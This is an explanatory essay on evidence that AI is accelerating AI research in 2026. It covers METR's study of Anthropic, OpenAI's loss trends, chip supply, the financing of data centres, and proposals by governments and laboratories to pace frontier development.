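If machines are becoming inventors, the companies that build AI should notice first. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR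 as saying that one year had brought as much progress on benchmarks as the previous two. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and found nothing that would obviously stop the pace from rising further.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help rivals.

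In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Better methods are only one source of progress, so researchers would have to be finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work would have to speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Cotra put today's speedup in researchers' work at about ten times, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

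Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy them more computers. He used a formula in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

A company can double its progress by getting 3.5 times as much work from its researchers on the same computers, or by doubling both the work and the computers. After accounting for the extra computers, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. This makes Good's loop look weaker and Land's a little stronger, because the company has to buy the computers with money from customers or investors.

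OpenAI's figures are more dramatic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the perplexity of the company's models after their initial training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that its logarithm fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

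One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary research at once. If this is right, the fall doesn't show that research has sped up, and it should slow once the backlog is gone, whereas it should continue or steepen if AI is doing the work. There is less than a year of data, which is too little to tell which explanation is correct.

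The evidence from chip supply is clearer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by its analyst Josh You, reports growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put growth in 2023 at about six times. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from under five months to nine, whereas Land's singularity needs each doubling to take less time than the last.

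Newer chips do run more AI work per unit of raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw computing power. The physical part of the loop is still growing very fast, but its growth is closer to a steady compound rate than to an explosion.

### Who pays for the machines

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle build most of the data centres. 鲍, in *谁将为AI超级周期买单？*, reports a Chinese broker's estimate from July 2026 that the five companies would spend about $780 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and take in about $650 billion in cash from their operations. Even if they paid no dividends, lenders and shareholders would have to supply the remaining 17% of the spending. In practice they have supplied more. 虎嗅's *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026) puts the companies' new debt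 at 32% of this spending, up from 9%. By December analysts expected the spending to take all of their operating cash until 2028.

Most of that operating cash comes from advertising, shopping and software that people were already buying. AI customers contribute much less. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of what the five companies spend in a quarter. If all other AI developers spent three times as much, the total would be about 20%. AI revenue therefore pays for roughly a twentieth to a fifth of the investment, lenders and shareholders for a sixth to a third, and older businesses for the rest. This comparison is unfavourable to a young industry, because a data centre earns money for years after it is paid for.

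Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, equal to about 97% of its operating costs. But Anthropic has promised to buy $895.4 billion of computing, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

On these figures, the loop from AI to money and back to AI is not yet closed, because investment still depends on advertising revenue and on savers who buy bonds. It may close soon. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. If revenue pays for a tenth of the investment now, and it triples each year while investment doubles, it will catch up in just under six years. If revenue growth slows to the same rate as investment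 growth, revenue will never catch up.

### Who is steering

In 2026 governments and companies tried several times to change the pace of AI, and each attempt provides different evidence about control. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that one of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

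A government that can use licences to slow a foreign AI laboratory has some control over where AI develops and how fast. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Land could answer that Washington is a competitor in the race and is only holding back a rival, which is a fair description of its motive. But Washington could use licences to slow American laboratories too, and has simply not decided to.

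In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The letter is evidence that people working on AI want to change its direction but don't think they can do so from their own positions, so they are appealing to the government as the fish farmers in Alexander's story might appeal to a king.

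Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, while METR was finding that his company had doubled its pace. This looks like hypocrisy, but it is also how he would act if he wanted every company to slow down and wouldn't slow his own alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus this way. In it, Anthropic commits to admitting outside evaluators but not to slowing down by itself, and warns that it will lose to its rivals unless AI does more of the work of improving AI. The warning suits Land's argument very well, but it describes only what one company can do alone.

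In November Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. If everybody observed it, such a wait would turn runaway acceleration into steady progress. Suppose the first new model takes six months to build and each one after that takes half as long as the last. Without a wait, infinitely many models would fit into twelve months. With a three-month wait after each, the first ten would take about three and a half years, and there could never be more than four a year.

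On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested perplexity as the measure. Four days later Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that perplexity leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, so a company could stay under the limit and still build much stronger models. The rival laboratories have begun to share data they would normally hide, as the fishermen of Alanya did at first, but they haven't agreed on a rule.

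David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that established companies would use the rules to shut out competitors. This does happen, as when German guilds had the ribbon loom banned. Anthropic could afford expensive tests more easily than a new company could. A limit on the strongest models, however, would bind the leaders first and let others catch up. The charge is therefore plausible for the tests but weak for the limit. The charge and Land's view can't both be fully true, because rules can shut out competitors only if they work.

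### Measures that would tell the views apart

Land, Alexander and Andreessen all expect fast growth for now, so more growth won't decide between them. Three other measures would.

| Measure | Land | Alexander | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pauses alone | Rivals replace it for good | Rivals replace it, unless a rule binds them too | It loses customers only if its products get worse |
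| A rule limits the pace | Development moves elsewhere and the old pace returns | The pace stays lower while someone enforces the rule | The pace stays lower and people are worse off |
| Share of output that people buy and direct | Falls toward nothing | Falls unless people coordinate | Stays high |

For the first, researchers could follow a company's revenue, staff and funding for a year after it stops training stronger models, and compare them with its rivals'. No leading company has yet paused for long while the others went on. The closest case was accidental. If gw is right, OpenAI made little progress in the first stage of training for two years but remained one of the leaders by improving its models in other ways. If so, a company can fall behind in something important and recover, though OpenAI never stopped altogether.

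For the second, the test is whether a rule changes what companies do or only describes it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI greatly accelerates the company's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in early November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the main one. In an amended share filing on 10 November, it said it had met the main threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had seen in current ones. The threshold passes the test if Anthropic then does something costly that its rivals don't. The chip rule is easier to check, because Moonshot's release dates are public. If its next gaps are no longer than the last ones, the rule has failed.

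The third is the hardest to measure and the closest to what Land claims. Statisticians already record how much of the world's output households buy. They would also need to record how much companies sell to buyers that are software, and how many large decisions a person could have reversed. According to METR, AI at Anthropic cannot yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers there see signs that it soon might. If AI gains that ability while household purchases hold steady, people will have stopped directing the work before they stop buying its results.
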